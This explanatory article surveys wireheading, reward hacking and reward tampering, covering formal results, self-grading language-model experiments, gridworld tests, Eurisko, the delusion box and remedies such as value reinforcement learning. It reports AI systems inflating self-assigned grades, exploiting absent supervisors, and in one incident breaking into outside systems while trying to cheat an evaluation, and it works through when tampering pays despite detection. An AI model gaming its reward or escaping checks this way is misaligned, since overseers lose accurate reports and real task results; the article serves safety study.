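# How wireheading and reward hijacking corrupt an agent's goals and decisions

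## Reward, proxies and the steps of a decision

Wireheading is the direct stimulation or alteration of an agent's own reward signal, instead of earning the reward by reaching a goal. In neuroscience and fiction, the word refers to electrical stimulation of the brain's reward areas. Artificial intelligence researchers use it for a program that raises its own score without doing its task. Both are extreme cases of a more common problem. Programs, animals and people learn from signals that usually accompany success, such as points, pleasure, praise and pay, and they can keep pursuing a signal after it stops indicating success.

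An agent here is anything that perceives its surroundings, chooses actions and adjusts to how well they turn out. This broad definition covers a chess program, a rat and a shopkeeper. The same kind of fault occurs in all three, but the evidence comes from different fields, and what is found in one does not always apply to the others.

### The decision cycle

An agent's behavior is often described as a loop. John Boyd, a US Air Force colonel, devised the best-known version for fighter pilots, the OODA loop (observe, orient, decide, act). *Agentic AI's OODA Loop Problem* applies it to AI agents, which run through the loop repeatedly while their surroundings change. A variant with the steps perceiving, reasoning, communicating and acting suits this subject better. It combines Boyd's orienting and deciding into reasoning, and it makes communication a separate step because so much reward reaches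 an agent through other people, such as raters, customers, teachers and employers.

A household cleaning robot in a kitchen after dinner perceives crumbs under the table through its camera. It reasons that a chair blocks the way and that its battery will last for the kitchen but not for the hall. It then communicates, by sending its owner a message asking for help with the chair, and acts, by sweeping. The next camera image shows a changed floor, and the steps repeat. A person with a broom goes through the same steps, but less neatly, and may ask about the chair before thinking about anything else. Whatever the order, each step depends on the others, so if the camera shows a dirty floor as clean, even an excellent planner will plan no cleaning.

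### Reward, value and policy

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program improves by trial and error. After each action, the program receives a reward, which is a numerical score for the latest step. Its policy is the rule it uses to pick an action in each situation, and it learns by changing the policy to increase the total reward.

Reward differs from value. Value is the total future reward that an agent can expect from a situation $s$ if it follows a policy $\pi$:

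$$V^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \dots\right]$$

Here $r_1$ is the next reward, $r_2$ is the one after it, and the discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Suppose the robot earns nothing for two moves across the room and ten points for the crumbs on the third. With $\gamma = 0.9$, its starting position has a value of 0.81 × 10 = 8.1, although no reward arrives there. Reward is what the robot has already received, while value is a forecast that guides its choices. The two can fail separately, since a faulty sensor may deliver reward for nothing, and a forecast may be far higher than the reward that follows.

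The robot's designer wants a clean floor, but the robot's reward is a number that code computes from camera images. Africa and Ting (2025), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, write the intended reward as $R^*(s)$, a function of the true state of the world, and the implemented reward as $\tilde{R}(o)$, a function of observations. The agent optimises only the implemented reward and has no access to the intended one. This distinction applies more loosely to animals and people, since no designer wrote down an intended reward for them. What a pleasure usually led to while the species evolved could stand in for it, as could what a person wants on reflection, but the two may differ.

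A proxy is something that an agent or its designer measures or pursues in place of the real goal because the two usually go together. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) requires a proxy reward to correlate with the true reward over the states and actions produced by a base policy, which is some kind of ordinary behaviour. In one of its examples, average speed is a fair proxy for commuting time. Under typical human driving, higher average speed goes with shorter commutes, but a policy that optimised the proxy ended up with less true reward than human drivers achieve. The paper uses this shortfall as its test for reward hacking.

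### Reward hacking, reward tampering and wireheading

Reward hacking means earning high implemented reward in a way that the designer did not intend. In the wording of *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026), the agent performs well according to the proxy reward and poorly according to the true one. The first formal definition came from Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. Write $J(\pi)$ for the total true reward that a policy can expect and $\tilde{J}(\pi)$ for the total proxy reward. The proxy is hackable if there are two policies for which

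$$\tilde{J}(\pi') > \tilde{J}(\pi) \quad \text{and} \quad J(\pi') < J(\pi),$$

so that a switch from $\pi$ to $\pi'$ improves the score and worsens the result. Leave aside the trivial case of a proxy that ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does. Then, across the set of all policies that may choose at random, Skalse and colleagues proved that a pair of reward functions escapes hackability only if one of them is constant, which is to say useless for teaching anything. Almost every imperfect measure therefore leaves room for hacking. The theorem establishes that a bad policy exists; whether a particular learner will find it is a separate matter.

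The cleaning robot shows how the narrower terms fit inside the wider one. Suppose it gets a point for every patch of dirt that disappears from its camera image.

- It tips out its dustbin and sweeps up the same dust again. The points mount and the floor gets no cleaner, but the camera, the code and the owner are all as they were. This is reward hacking and nothing narrower.
- It covers its lens, and all the dirt vanishes from the image at once. This is reward tampering: reward hacking that alters the process producing the reward.
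- It finds the place in memory that holds its score and writes in the largest number that fits. This is wireheading, and because it alters the process that produces the reward, it is reward tampering and reward hacking as well.

The last two cases adapt examples from *Categorizing Wireheading in Partially Embedded Agents* (Majha, Sarkar and Zagami, 2019). The distinctions matter in practice because the remedies differ. A designer who scores the state of the floor at the end of the day, instead of each vanished patch, stops the dustbin trick. A better scoring rule does not help against a robot that can overwrite the score. Africa and Ting make the same point more generally, saying that ordinary reward hacking calls for a more careful statement of the objective, while wireheading calls for a system in which the agent cannot control its reward signal.

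Other papers define and relate these terms differently. Africa and Ting count wireheading as a subset of reward hacking, but they apply the word to any manipulation of the measurement process, which includes covering the lens. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, connect wireheading with interference in the reward function's code or output. Majha and colleagues treat wireheading and specification gaming, the exploitation of flaws in a reward function's design, as two kinds of misalignment, neither of which contains the other, and conjecture that there is no third. *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (2025) makes tampering and wireheading two of six separate categories. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) lists reward tampering among the synonyms and close relatives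 of reward hacking.

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy uses the term "wireheading" most loosely. In *Utility function security in artificially intelligent agents* (2014), he extends it to counterfeiting currency, cheating in exams and paying for favourable product reviews, reasoning that people in each case go straight for the reward and skip the productive work. In another sense of the term, an agent wireheads someone else. AISafety.info, an educational website, mentions thought experiments in which a powerful AI with the goal of making humans happy "wireheads" them by pumping them full of heroin.

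"Reward hijacking" has no settled definition. Security researchers mostly use "hijacking" for attacks from outside. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) uses "goal hijacking" for an attacker slipping a second objective into an agent's task, for example by getting it to put advertisements into a summary, but also classes reward hacking as hijacking. Majha and colleagues, by contrast, write of an agent that hijacks its own reward signal. From here on, reward hijacking is the umbrella term for every case in which a proxy replaces the goal in steering an agent, whoever or whatever caused it. This includes cases involving people, who have no designer and no implemented reward in the programmer's sense. Reward hacking, reward tampering and wireheading keep their nested meanings from the robot example.

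### Three places to tamper

An agent can tamper with the process that produces its reward at three points. One is the reward function, the code that turns observations into a number. Some versions of Super Mario contain a bug that lets a player run arbitrary code by making a particular series of moves. Everitt and colleagues observe that a capable agent could use this bug to raise the score directly.

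The inputs to the reward function can also be corrupted. In a hypothetical case from the same paper, a self-driving car discovers a fault in its GPS receiver that makes it appear to be at its destination, and stops driving. The reward function still works as its programmers wrote it, but the information it receives is false. The extreme case is a delusion box, an imagined device that gives an agent complete control over these inputs.

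Engineers often train a reward function on human judgements because a good one is hard to write by hand. An agent that can sway the people giving those judgements can therefore sway its reward. Everitt and colleagues suggest, only as a hypothesis they cite, that social media algorithms influence their users' emotional state to generate more likes. There is firmer evidence from language models. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) cites work in which training on human preferences made models more persuasive, so that evaluators accepted wrong answers more often. Whether such persuasion is tampering is debatable. It is tampering if it changes the evaluators' standards, but if it only exploits weaknesses they already had, it is closer to the trick with the dustbin.

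*Causal Machine Learning* (2022) gives the same threefold list and uses "wireheading" only for rewriting the reward function's code. Everitt and colleagues use two categories and count tampering with feedback as tampering with the function, because feedback shapes the function. Keeping feedback separate is more useful for comparing machines with people, because flattery and argument work on a human judge but not on a sensor such as a thermometer.

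None of this can happen unless the agent can influence its own feedback. *REALab* (2020) starts from that condition, which standard reinforcement learning theory leaves out by assuming that the reward an agent observes always matches the true reward. The assumption fails when the agent and its feedback mechanism are parts of one causally connected world, like a robot and its camera. Controlled experiments have since produced reward tampering in language models, though under conditions the experimenters constructed, according to the short history of the field in *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026).

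### Where the word comes from

Wireheading goes back to the 1950s, when James Olds and Peter Milner let rats press a lever to send current into their own brains. Most accounts trace the word "wireheading" to these experiments, but the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2001), in the glossary of *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, credits Larry Niven's 1969 story "Death by Ecstasy", about people who wire their pleasure centres with electrodes. He also mentions Spider Robinson's novel *Mindkiller* (1982). The two accounts are compatible, since fiction supplied the name for an idea that came from the laboratory.

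In the same entry, Yudkowsky applies the word to machines, defining a "wirehead AI" as one that has substituted the indicator of success for the goal itself. Eurisko, a program that Douglas Lenat described in 1983, provided an actual case. It invented its own rules of thumb and rated the worth of each. One rule's rating rose almost to the maximum of 999. Lenat's team investigated and found that when other rules produced a highly rated conjecture, this rule added its own name to the list of discoverers. Lenat eventually fixed this by adding a small core of code that the rest of the program could not modify.

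Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist, illustrated the idea with a chess-playing robot in a March 2008 lecture, transcribed as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009). He imagined a register inside the robot that counts the games it has won. If the robot's objective is to make this register as large as possible, a subprogram can increase the number without playing chess. Omohundro held that the problem does not arise if the objective refers to what should happen in the world. Yampolskiy was less confident and concluded that wireheading in rational, self-improving systems above a certain level of ability remained unsolved.

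### Captured steps

Omohundro's register is one place where the signal can stop tracking the goal, but a decision has several such places. A step of the decision cycle is captured when it serves a proxy instead of the goal, and one step can be captured while the rest work as they should. For example, the robot with the covered lens may plan flawlessly and report honestly, even though it is working from a blank picture. In the last row of the table, money stands for instrumental goals, which an agent wants as a means to something else, as opposed to terminal goals, which it wants for their own sake.

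| Step | A proxy that can capture it | The distortion that results |
|---|---|---|
| Perceiving | Sights or sensor readings that normally accompany success | The agent arranges for the signs of success to appear and leaves the world as it was |
| Reasoning | The comfort or reward that comes with holding a belief | Motivated reasoning: the agent works towards the conclusion it wants instead of following the evidence |
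| Communicating | The approval of listeners, raters or customers | The agent says what pleases, whether or not it is true |
| Acting | An addictive stimulus, or a means such as money | The agent repeats whatever delivers the stimulus, or piles up the means, and neglects its other goals |

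## When controlling the reward signal pays more than doing the task

A cleaning robot gains by covering its camera lens only if that earns more reward than sweeping. Suppose its designer rewards it every minute for how clean the floor looks in the camera image, on a scale from 0 to 1. The family keeps dropping crumbs, so even constant sweeping earns at most 0.6 a minute, while a covered lens earns 1. Africa and Ting derived a general result from this kind of comparison and tested it on language models.

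### The dominance lemma

The setting is a partially observable Markov decision process, the standard model of an agent that cannot see the whole state of its world. At each step the agent takes an action $a$, the world moves to a new state $s'$, and the agent receives an observation $o$ with probability $O(o \mid s', a)$. The implemented reward $\tilde{R}(o)$ depends only on the observation.

The problem arises because that probability depends on the action as well as the state. Sweeping changes what the camera shows only by changing the floor, and Africa and Ting call such actions task-focused. Putting a cloth over the lens changes the picture directly, without changing the floor. They call choosing such an action to exploit the observation channel wireheading, using the term broadly to cover all reward tampering.

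The lemma rests on three assumptions, with rewards between 0 and 1:

1. *Manipulation.* There is a tampering action $a_w$ whose expected reward is 1, the maximum, whatever state the world is in.
2. *Task limit.* No task-focused action has an expected reward above some bound $r_{\text{task}}$, which is less than 1.
3. *Availability.* The agent can take $a_w$ in every state.

Tampering is therefore worth strictly more than any task-focused action, in every state and for every discount factor $\gamma \in [0, 1)$.

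For the proof, write $Q^*(s,a)$ for the total discounted reward an agent can expect if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and from then on does whatever earns the most implemented reward. An agent that tampers at every step collects

$$1 + \gamma + \gamma^2 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}.$$

No policy can beat this, because no single step can pay more than 1. Now let the agent spend one step on the task. It earns at most $r_{\text{task}}$ for that step, and after it at most the best possible total, discounted once:

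$$Q^*(s,a) \le r_{\text{task}} + \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}.$$

Subtracting this from the value of tampering leaves

$$Q^*(s,a_w) - Q^*(s,a) \ge \frac{1}{1-\gamma} - r_{\text{task}} - \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma} = 1 - r_{\text{task}} > 0.$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$, the robot that keeps its lens covered from the start earns 10 in total. If it sweeps for one minute and then covers the lens, it earns at most 0.6 + 0.9 × 10 = 9.6. If it sweeps forever, it earns at most 6.

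One minute of honest work has a shortfall of 0.4 for any discount factor, so making the robot more or less patient does not help. A robot with $\gamma = 0$, which cares only about the next reward, still prefers 1 to 0.6. Making the floor easier to clean reduces the shortfall, but it reaches zero only when honest work earns the maximum reward, and then the robot is indifferent. The proof does not use the intended reward, so the state of the floor does not affect the outcome.

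The proof is short because its assumptions already imply most of the conclusion. Like the theorem on hackable rewards, it does not show whether a learner will find the policy in question.

### Language models that grade themselves

Developers increasingly have language models assess their own output. In Constitutional AI, for example, a model criticises its own answers and the criticism goes into its training data. Africa and Ting built the simplest case in which such an assessment could corrupt the reward. Each action consists of a written answer and a grade between 0 and 1 that the model gives itself. If the grade is the reward, then "answer anything, award 1" satisfies the lemma, because the model can always give itself the top grade and receive the maximum reward, while an honest grade for imperfect work earns less.

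They trained two models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, on three tasks: judging whether a film review is positive or negative, single-digit arithmetic, and summarising a news article in one sentence. Each run lasted 500 rounds and cycled through 100 examples. There were three conditions:

- In *Selfgrade*, the model answered, graded its answer and received the grade as its reward.
- In *Honest*, the model went through the same two steps, but its reward was an external score and its grade counted for nothing.
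- In *Control*, the model only answered, and its reward was the external score.

The comparison between Selfgrade and Honest matters most, because these two conditions differ only in whether the grade sets the reward.

On summarization, reward in Selfgrade climbed to about 0.95 while accuracy stayed near 0.05. In Control, Llama's accuracy on the same task reached about 0.20. Africa and Ting measured grade inflation as the average grade minus the average accuracy, which in Selfgrade was about 0.92 for summaries and about 0.20 for film reviews. They suggest that honest work on a vague task has a low expected reward, so the certain reward from a high grade looks better earlier in training.

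In the Honest condition, where grades had no effect on reward, inflation was still about 0.55 on summaries, but close to zero or negative on the other two tasks. Africa and Ting read the 0.55 as ordinary overconfidence, but the accuracy measure may account for part of it. Accuracy on summaries is a ROUGE score, which counts the overlap in wording with a reference summary, so a decent summary in different words scores low. A model that gives such a summary a good grade is wrong about the overlap but may be right about the quality. Comparing the conditions is safer than relying on the figure from either one alone, because both use the same measure.

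Llama mostly abandoned the tasks in Selfgrade. Mistral also inflated its grades, but still got 75% of the arithmetic right. Africa and Ting suggest that a capable model may treat the task and the tampering as two sources of reward that add up. This doesn't fit the set-up well, because a correct answer earned nothing by itself. Correct answers could have increased the reward indirectly, if Mistral tended to grade them higher, or training may simply have left an existing skill alone. Either way, unlike the robot, which has to choose between sweeping and covering the lens, a self-grader can do the arithmetic and award itself full marks in the same step, so it can hijack its reward without getting worse at the task.

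Both models are small by the standards of 2026, and the experimenters gave them the means to tamper. Africa and Ting also warn that separating grades from reward may not be enough for a model that understands its situation, because it could still inflate its grades to influence a decision about its deployment.

### Two older demonstrations

*Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* (Johnson, 1984) describes the records behind the credit-claiming rule in Lenat's program. Eurisko stored each concept as a set of labelled slots, including one for the concept's worth and one for its creator's name. The worth normally depended on results. When Eurisko was designing fleets for a space war game, the energy gun's worth fell from 500 to 100 because simulated battles showed that ships could easily carry enough armour to stop it. The credit-claiming rule, which Johnson said "had learned how to cheat",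 gained its worth solely from false entries in the creator slots.

Eurisko generated variants of its rules and kept those with high ratings, a process Johnson compares to genetic evolution. A rule that happened to write in a slot that raised its rating therefore did well. Selecting rules by a score they could corrupt was enough to produce cheating, even though no part of the program predicted that cheating would work.

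*AIXIJS* (Aslanides, 2016) demonstrates an agent that uses foresight to take control of its reward. It is one of a set of small simulated agents that approximate AIXI, a theoretical model of a maximally intelligent agent. The agent plans six steps ahead as it searches a maze for a tile that dispenses reward. The maze also contains a blue tile that replaces every later reward with the largest whole number the programming language can safely handle, about 10<sup>16</sup>. At first the agent looks for the dispenser normally, but once the blue tile comes within six steps, it drops the search and goes straight there. From then on, in Aslanides's words, "every action is bliss", and the agent does nothing useful.

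Majha and colleagues later added tiles that tampered at other points, replacing the reward function, the agent's observations or the process that generates those observations. Their simulated agents used these tiles too. Agents with little computing power sometimes missed the blue tile, but those that planned far enough ahead used it consistently.

These mazes confirm that a reward-maximising planner behaves as the theory predicts. They are weaker evidence about how an agent would discover tampering for itself. The agent headed for the blue tile without ever having stepped on it, so its model of the maze must already have included the tile's effect.

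### Language-model agents in gridworlds

Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, gave language models a less tailored opportunity to hack their reward. They converted the AI Safety Gridworlds, a set of nine small puzzle worlds from 2017, into text. Some of these worlds track both an observed reward, which the agent receives, and a hidden reward, which measures what the designer wanted. The prompt contained the grid, the agent's identity and the available actions, but not the goal. Four models played 100 episodes of up to 50 steps in each world, without training on the task.

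Only one of the worlds, Tomato Watering, tests for tampering. The agent is supposed to water tomato plants, but it can also use a bucket to make them all look watered.

| Model in Tomato Watering | Observed reward | Hidden reward |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 13.26 | 3.41 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 10.72 | 3.64 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 7.78 | 3.78 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 5.01 | 5.01 |
| Approximate maximum | 55 | 15 |

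Three of the four models earned more observed reward than hidden reward, which would happen if they sometimes used the bucket. None came near the maximum observed reward, so they were not exploiting the bucket steadily. Some of the gap may also reflect aimless wandering, since nobody had told the models what the tomatoes were for.

The other worlds with two scores show reward hacking that doesn't tamper with the reward process, or other kinds of failure. In Absent Supervisor, a shortcut crosses a tile that carries a penalty only while a supervisor is present. All four models preferred the shortcut whether or not a supervisor was present, and GPT-5-mini finished with an observed reward of 28.09 and a hidden reward of 13.39. In Boat Race, the agent earns reward for crossing arrow tiles but is meant to complete laps. GPT-5-mini ended up repeatedly stepping on and off a single arrow.

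A model may score poorly on a hidden goal because it was never told the goal. Çağatan and Zhao tested this in Boat Race by telling Qwen3-235B-Instruct to complete laps. Its hidden reward rose from −9.06 to 21.96, so ignorance of the goal explained much of its low score. Yet Qwen3-235B-Thinking scored 48.42 without that instruction. A high hidden reward can also be misleading, because a model can earn it by accident. In an environment that tests whether an agent lets itself be switched off, the same Thinking model scored 41.27 because it mistook the interruption tile for an item to collect and walked into it.

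Çağatan and Zhao then used reinforcement learning to train smaller Qwen2.5 models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, on four of the worlds. They left out Tomato Watering, so the training results concern reward hacking in general, not tampering. Before training, these models scored near the bottom in every world, with no comparable gap between observed and hidden reward. After training in Boat Race, the 7- and 14-billion-parameter models had an observed reward of about 22 and a hidden reward near 0, while full laps would have earned about 50. In Absent Supervisor, the 14-billion-parameter model reached about 40 observed and 25 hidden. The researchers stopped this model's runs in both worlds before they had fully converged.

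Several standard remedies failed. Crediting individual steps instead of whole episodes changed nothing, and neither did showing the model its last ten steps instead of its last two. A prompt that encouraged exploration only delayed the model's switch to the shortcut. A small bonus for randomness had no effect on the hacking, and a larger one made the output incoherent.

Boat Race also qualifies the lesson of the lemma. The untrained Qwen3-235B-Thinking went round the track as intended and earned an observed reward of 24.07, while the trained models earned about 22 from their loop. This compares different models, but it gives no sign that the loop earned more reward than racing. The trained models found the loop at once and training reinforced it. They never tried a full lap, so training could not reinforce that instead. Reward hacking can thus develop even when it earns no more reward than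 the intended behaviour, and an agent may even drift into tampering that its reward does not favour and that spoils its later learning.

### When the assumptions fail

Real tampering usually costs something. Suppose that keeping the lens covered takes effort that reduces the robot's reward by $c$ every minute. Tampering then pays $1 - c$, and sweeping is better once $c$ exceeds 0.4. A cost that falls only once, such as the work of fetching a cloth, deters much less. If that cost is $K$, tampering for ever is worth $10 - K$ against 6 for sweeping, so the robot gains from any cloth that costs less than 4. The general threshold is

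$$K < \frac{1 - r_{\text{task}}}{1 - \gamma},$$

which rises to 40 when $\gamma = 0.99$. A lock that would stop a short-sighted agent may therefore fail to deter a patient one. These sums also assume that the cost reaches the agent's reward. A fine delivered through the signal that the agent controls is no deterrent, because the tampering wipes it out along with everything else.

If tampering works only for a while, the outcome depends on what happens afterwards. If the owner pulls off the cloth after three minutes and sends the robot back to work, the robot earns 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 from the covered lens and at most 0.729 × 6 from the sweeping that follows. The total is about 7.1, which still beats 6. Even one minute of tampering would be worthwhile. Africa and Ting list lasting availability and a sustained advantage among the conditions that favour wireheading, but an agent that loses nothing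 when discovered needs neither. If the owner instead switches the robot off for good, three minutes of tampering are worth only 2.71, and the robot would have to go undetected for nine minutes before tampering beat a lifetime of sweeping. Detection therefore deters this robot only if it comes quickly and takes away later reward.

An agent that does not know about an opportunity cannot plan to use it. The maze agent kept looking for the dispenser as long as the blue tile lay beyond its six-step horizon. This protection weakens as planning improves. A planner also acts on its beliefs about how the reward is produced, and those beliefs can be wrong. In July 2026, OpenAI models undergoing a cybersecurity evaluation broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) names attempts to cheat on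 the evaluation as a primary driver. Many of the agents already had the right answer but kept going for days because they wrongly assumed the grader would also check how they had found it, so the extra effort did not raise their scores.

A pure trial-and-error learner faces a different limit, since training cannot reinforce an action that the learner never takes. The self-grading experiment removed this limit because a high grade is easy to produce by chance. In the gridworlds, the limit kept the models from learning what the designers wanted. The models never sampled the safe route or the full lap, so even a finer method of assigning credit could not reinforce either one. An agent that never tampers during training may therefore have no incentive to do so, or it may have a strong incentive and never have come across the means. In the second case, a single accidental success after release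 could start teaching the agent to tamper, if it is still learning. An agent that plans with a model of the world does not need such an accident to start tampering.

### Treating reward as evidence about the goal

Accounting for resource use, detection and ignorance doesn't change the lemma's assumption that the agent is trying to maximise the reward it receives. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2016) drops this assumption and describes an agent that treats reward as information about what its designer wants.

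In one example, a judge looks at a chess program's board and issues a reward of 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. The program receives only the reward its sensor reports, and it may be able to modify the sensor. An ordinary reinforcement learner that is intelligent enough would make the sensor report 1 instead of trying to win. One alternative is to give the program a utility function, a rule that assigns a number to each state of the world, and have it maximise that number directly, so that its goal doesn't depend on the sensor. But someone must write the utility function, which is feasible for chess and very hard for an aim such as making people happy.

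In value reinforcement learning, the agent starts out uncertain about which utility function is the true one and learns from its rewards. It has two sets of beliefs. The first, $B$, covers how the world works: $B(s \mid a)$ is the probability that action $a$ leads to state $s$, and $B(r \mid s)$ the probability of then seeing reward $r$. The second, $C$, covers the goal: $C(u)$ is the probability that $u$ is the true utility function, and $C(u \mid s, r)$ is that probability after the agent has seen reward $r$ in state $s$. The value of an action is

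$$V(a) = \sum_{s} B(s \mid a) \sum_{r} B(r \mid s) \sum_{u} u(s)\, C(u \mid s, r).$$

The agent predicts where an action might lead and what reward it would see there. It then works out what that reward would imply about the goal, and how good the state would be under that goal.

This change alone achieves nothing, because an agent that sees reward $r$ in state $s$ keeps only the utility functions that assign $r$ to $s$. It then values the state at exactly $r$, so maximising $V$ amounts to maximising reward.

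Everitt and Hutter illustrate the failure with an agent that is unsure which of two utility functions is true. Both give 0 to a neutral position. The true function, to which the agent assigns a probability of 2/3, gives −1 to a loss, while the false one, with a probability of 1/3, gives +1. The agent considers losing on purpose while jamming its sensor so that it reports a reward of 1. Only the false function fits a reward of 1 after a loss, so the agent would become certain that losing is good. It values this plan at 1 and the neutral position at 0, so it chooses to lose and rig the evidence in favor of a goal that is easier to satisfy.

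Their remedy is a constraint on actions. The agent may take an action only if, for every state $s$ that the action could lead to and every reward $r$,

$$B(r \mid s) = C(r \mid s).$$

The left side is the probability the agent assigns to seeing the reward. The right side is the probability that the reward is deserved, given the agent's current beliefs about the goal. The two are equal when the sensor is intact. If the agent loses deliberately with a jammed sensor, it is certain it will see a reward of 1, but given its beliefs about the goal, the probability that it deserves that reward is only 1/3. Because the two probabilities differ, the agent is not allowed to take this action.

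Under this constraint, the agent cannot expect an action to shift its beliefs about the goal in any particular direction. Averaging the later beliefs over the rewards it might see gives back the beliefs it started with:

$$\sum_r C(u \mid s, r)\, B(r \mid s) = \sum_r C(u \mid s, r)\, C(r \mid s) = C(u).$$

The first step replaces $B$ with $C$, as the constraint allows, and the second is the law of total probability.

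Putting this into the value formula leaves

$$V(a) = \sum_{s,u} B(s \mid a)\, C(u)\, u(s),$$

from which the reward has disappeared. A loss is now worth 2/3 × (−1) + 1/3 × 1 = −1/3, and the agent prefers the neutral position.

The agent can still learn, because the reward it sees may change its beliefs. Everitt and Hutter compare this with looking for milk in the fridge. Deciding to look should not change a person's belief about whether there is milk, but seeing milk should. Tampering would be like holding a picture of milk in front of one's eyes while opening the door. They also considered programming the final formula directly and updating the agent's beliefs after each reward. They rejected this because the agent would judge plans by its present goals, and so would have a reason to avoid learning anything that might change those goals.

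The constraint is much more practical than a list of forbidden acts because the designer does not have to foresee how a robot might reach its sensor. The agent can test any action by comparing two of its own predictions. In a toy simulation with 20 states, some of which distorted the reward, an ordinary reinforcement learner always chose a state where the distortion produced the maximum reward of 3. Under most settings, the constrained agent's permitted actions led only to states with undistorted rewards.

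Everitt and Hutter proved the guarantee only for an agent that takes one action and receives one reward, and left longer sequences to later work. Their method removes the incentive to tamper but doesn't forbid all tampering. For example, jamming the sensor at 0 in a neutral position passes the test, since the agent already expected a reward of 0 there. They assume that tampering usually takes deliberate effort, which an agent without an incentive would not make. The method also doesn't stop anyone else from tampering with the agent's sensor.

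The strongest requirement is that the two sets of beliefs match whenever the sensor is intact. Everitt and Hutter sketch a way to derive the beliefs about the goal from a few situations the designer knows are free of tampering. Two such situations were enough in the toy simulation, which had ten candidate utility functions and seven possible rewards. Everitt and Hutter leave open how to find suitable candidates for a realistic task, and how well the protection would work if the beliefs matched only approximately.

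## Perception: when the senses are arranged to report success

Everitt and Hutter's chess program could jam its sensor so that a lost game registered as a win. Perception can also fail when every sensor works, because no agent can attend to everything and past rewards pull its attention towards some inputs and away from others. Most work on falsified senses is theoretical, while the evidence on captured attention comes mainly from experiments with programs, people and birds.

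### The delusion box

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Ring and Orseau asked what very intelligent agents would do if they could rewrite their own inputs. Their agents are variants of AIXI, the theoretical agent that the maze experiments approximated. Each starts with some degree of belief in every environment a computer program could generate, rules out those its observations contradict, and takes the action with the highest expected utility.

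The delusion box sits between the world and the agent. Each action has two parts, $a_t = \langle d_t, a^e_t \rangle$. The part $a^e_t$ acts on the world in the ordinary way, and the world returns an observation $o^e_t$. The part $d_t$ is a program that the box runs on this observation before the agent receives it, so the agent sees

$$o_t = d_t(o^e_t).$$

At first the box passes everything through unchanged, but the agent can replace its program with any other, including one that ignores the world. Ring and Orseau assume that the agent has explored enough to be as confident that the box exists as their argument requires.

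They compared four agents, which differ only in what gives them utility and how they weigh the future.

| Agent | What gives it utility | How it uses the box |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeking | The reward number contained in each observation | Sets the number to 1 and can leave the rest of the observation alone |
| Goal-seeking | Observations that pass a fixed test, the sooner the better | Shows itself the shortest sequence that passes |
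| Prediction-seeking | Correct predictions of its next observation | Shows itself a sequence it can predict |
| Knowledge-seeking | Observations that rule out as many possible environments as it can | Makes no lasting use of it |

The reward-seeking agent makes the same comparison as in the dominance lemma, except that it may be unsure whether the box exists. Let $P$ be the probability it assigns to the box and $\bar{r}$ the average reward it expects without using it. Trying the box is worth at least $P$. Leaving it alone is worth at most $P\bar{r} + (1 - P)$, which generously assumes perfect reward in a world with no box. The box wins once

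$$P > \frac{1}{2 - \bar{r}}.$$

For the cleaning robot, which can earn 0.6 a minute by sweeping, the threshold is about 0.71.

The goal-seeking agent needs much less evidence to choose the box, because its utility halves with every step of delay. Suppose the real task takes ten steps, while three false observations would pass the test. Doing the real task is worth $2^{-10}$ and using the box is worth at least $P \times 2^{-3}$, so the agent chooses the box once $P$ exceeds $2^{-7}$, which is less than 1%. This threshold falls further as the real task gets longer.

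A prediction-seeking agent makes many wrong predictions while learning a complicated world in detail. It makes fewer while learning only that the world contains a box, because many possible worlds fit that description. Once the agent believes the box exists, it can avoid the remaining errors by using the box to replace its observations of the world with ones it can already predict.

The same reasoning leads the knowledge-seeking agent to avoid the box. When the box runs a program the agent wrote, the agent learns nothing new from the output, because every world with a box would have produced the same output. To rule out more of those worlds, the agent has to let real observations through.

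Ring and Orseau conclude only that the agent "will not consistently use the delusion box", which leaves room for occasional use. They argue this for an ideal version that already knows the true environment, and they expect a learning agent to come to behave similarly. They describe their results as statements with arguments, not theorems with proofs. A larger limitation is that curiosity is this agent's only goal, so it would observe a dirty kitchen accurately but have no reason to clean it.

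Agents that use the box lose different things. The reward-seeking agent falsifies only its reward and can keep an accurate view of everything else. It may know that the task remains undone, so "delusion" hardly describes its condition. The goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents have to overwrite their observations, so they can no longer see the real environment. Ring and Orseau thought this was closer to what drugs do to people.

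An agent that blinds itself is in danger when the world can harm it. In the second half of the paper, the environment can rewrite the agent's code. The reward-seeking agent holds its reward at 1 but still observes the world accurately, so that it can protect its code. Ring and Orseau argue that, in a simplified case, its best behaviour is the same as that of an agent that seeks only to survive. The prediction-seeking agent needs information to stay alive, but taking in information leads to prediction errors. A goal-seeking agent might first make itself safe by hiding, removing threats or negotiating, and only then switch on the box.

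### How the evidence of failure disappears

Captured perception does its characteristic damage by removing the information that would show the agent it is failing. Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of a state $s$ after an observation $o$, shows how complete the loss can be:

$$P(s \mid o) = \frac{P(o \mid s)\,P(s)}{\sum_{s'} P(o \mid s')\,P(s')}.$$

With a cloth over its lens, the cleaning robot receives the same blank picture whatever the state of the floor. $P(o \mid s)$ is then equal for every $s$ and cancels out of Bayes' rule, which leaves $P(s \mid o) = P(s)$. The robot keeps its earlier belief about the floor, and more pictures will not change it.

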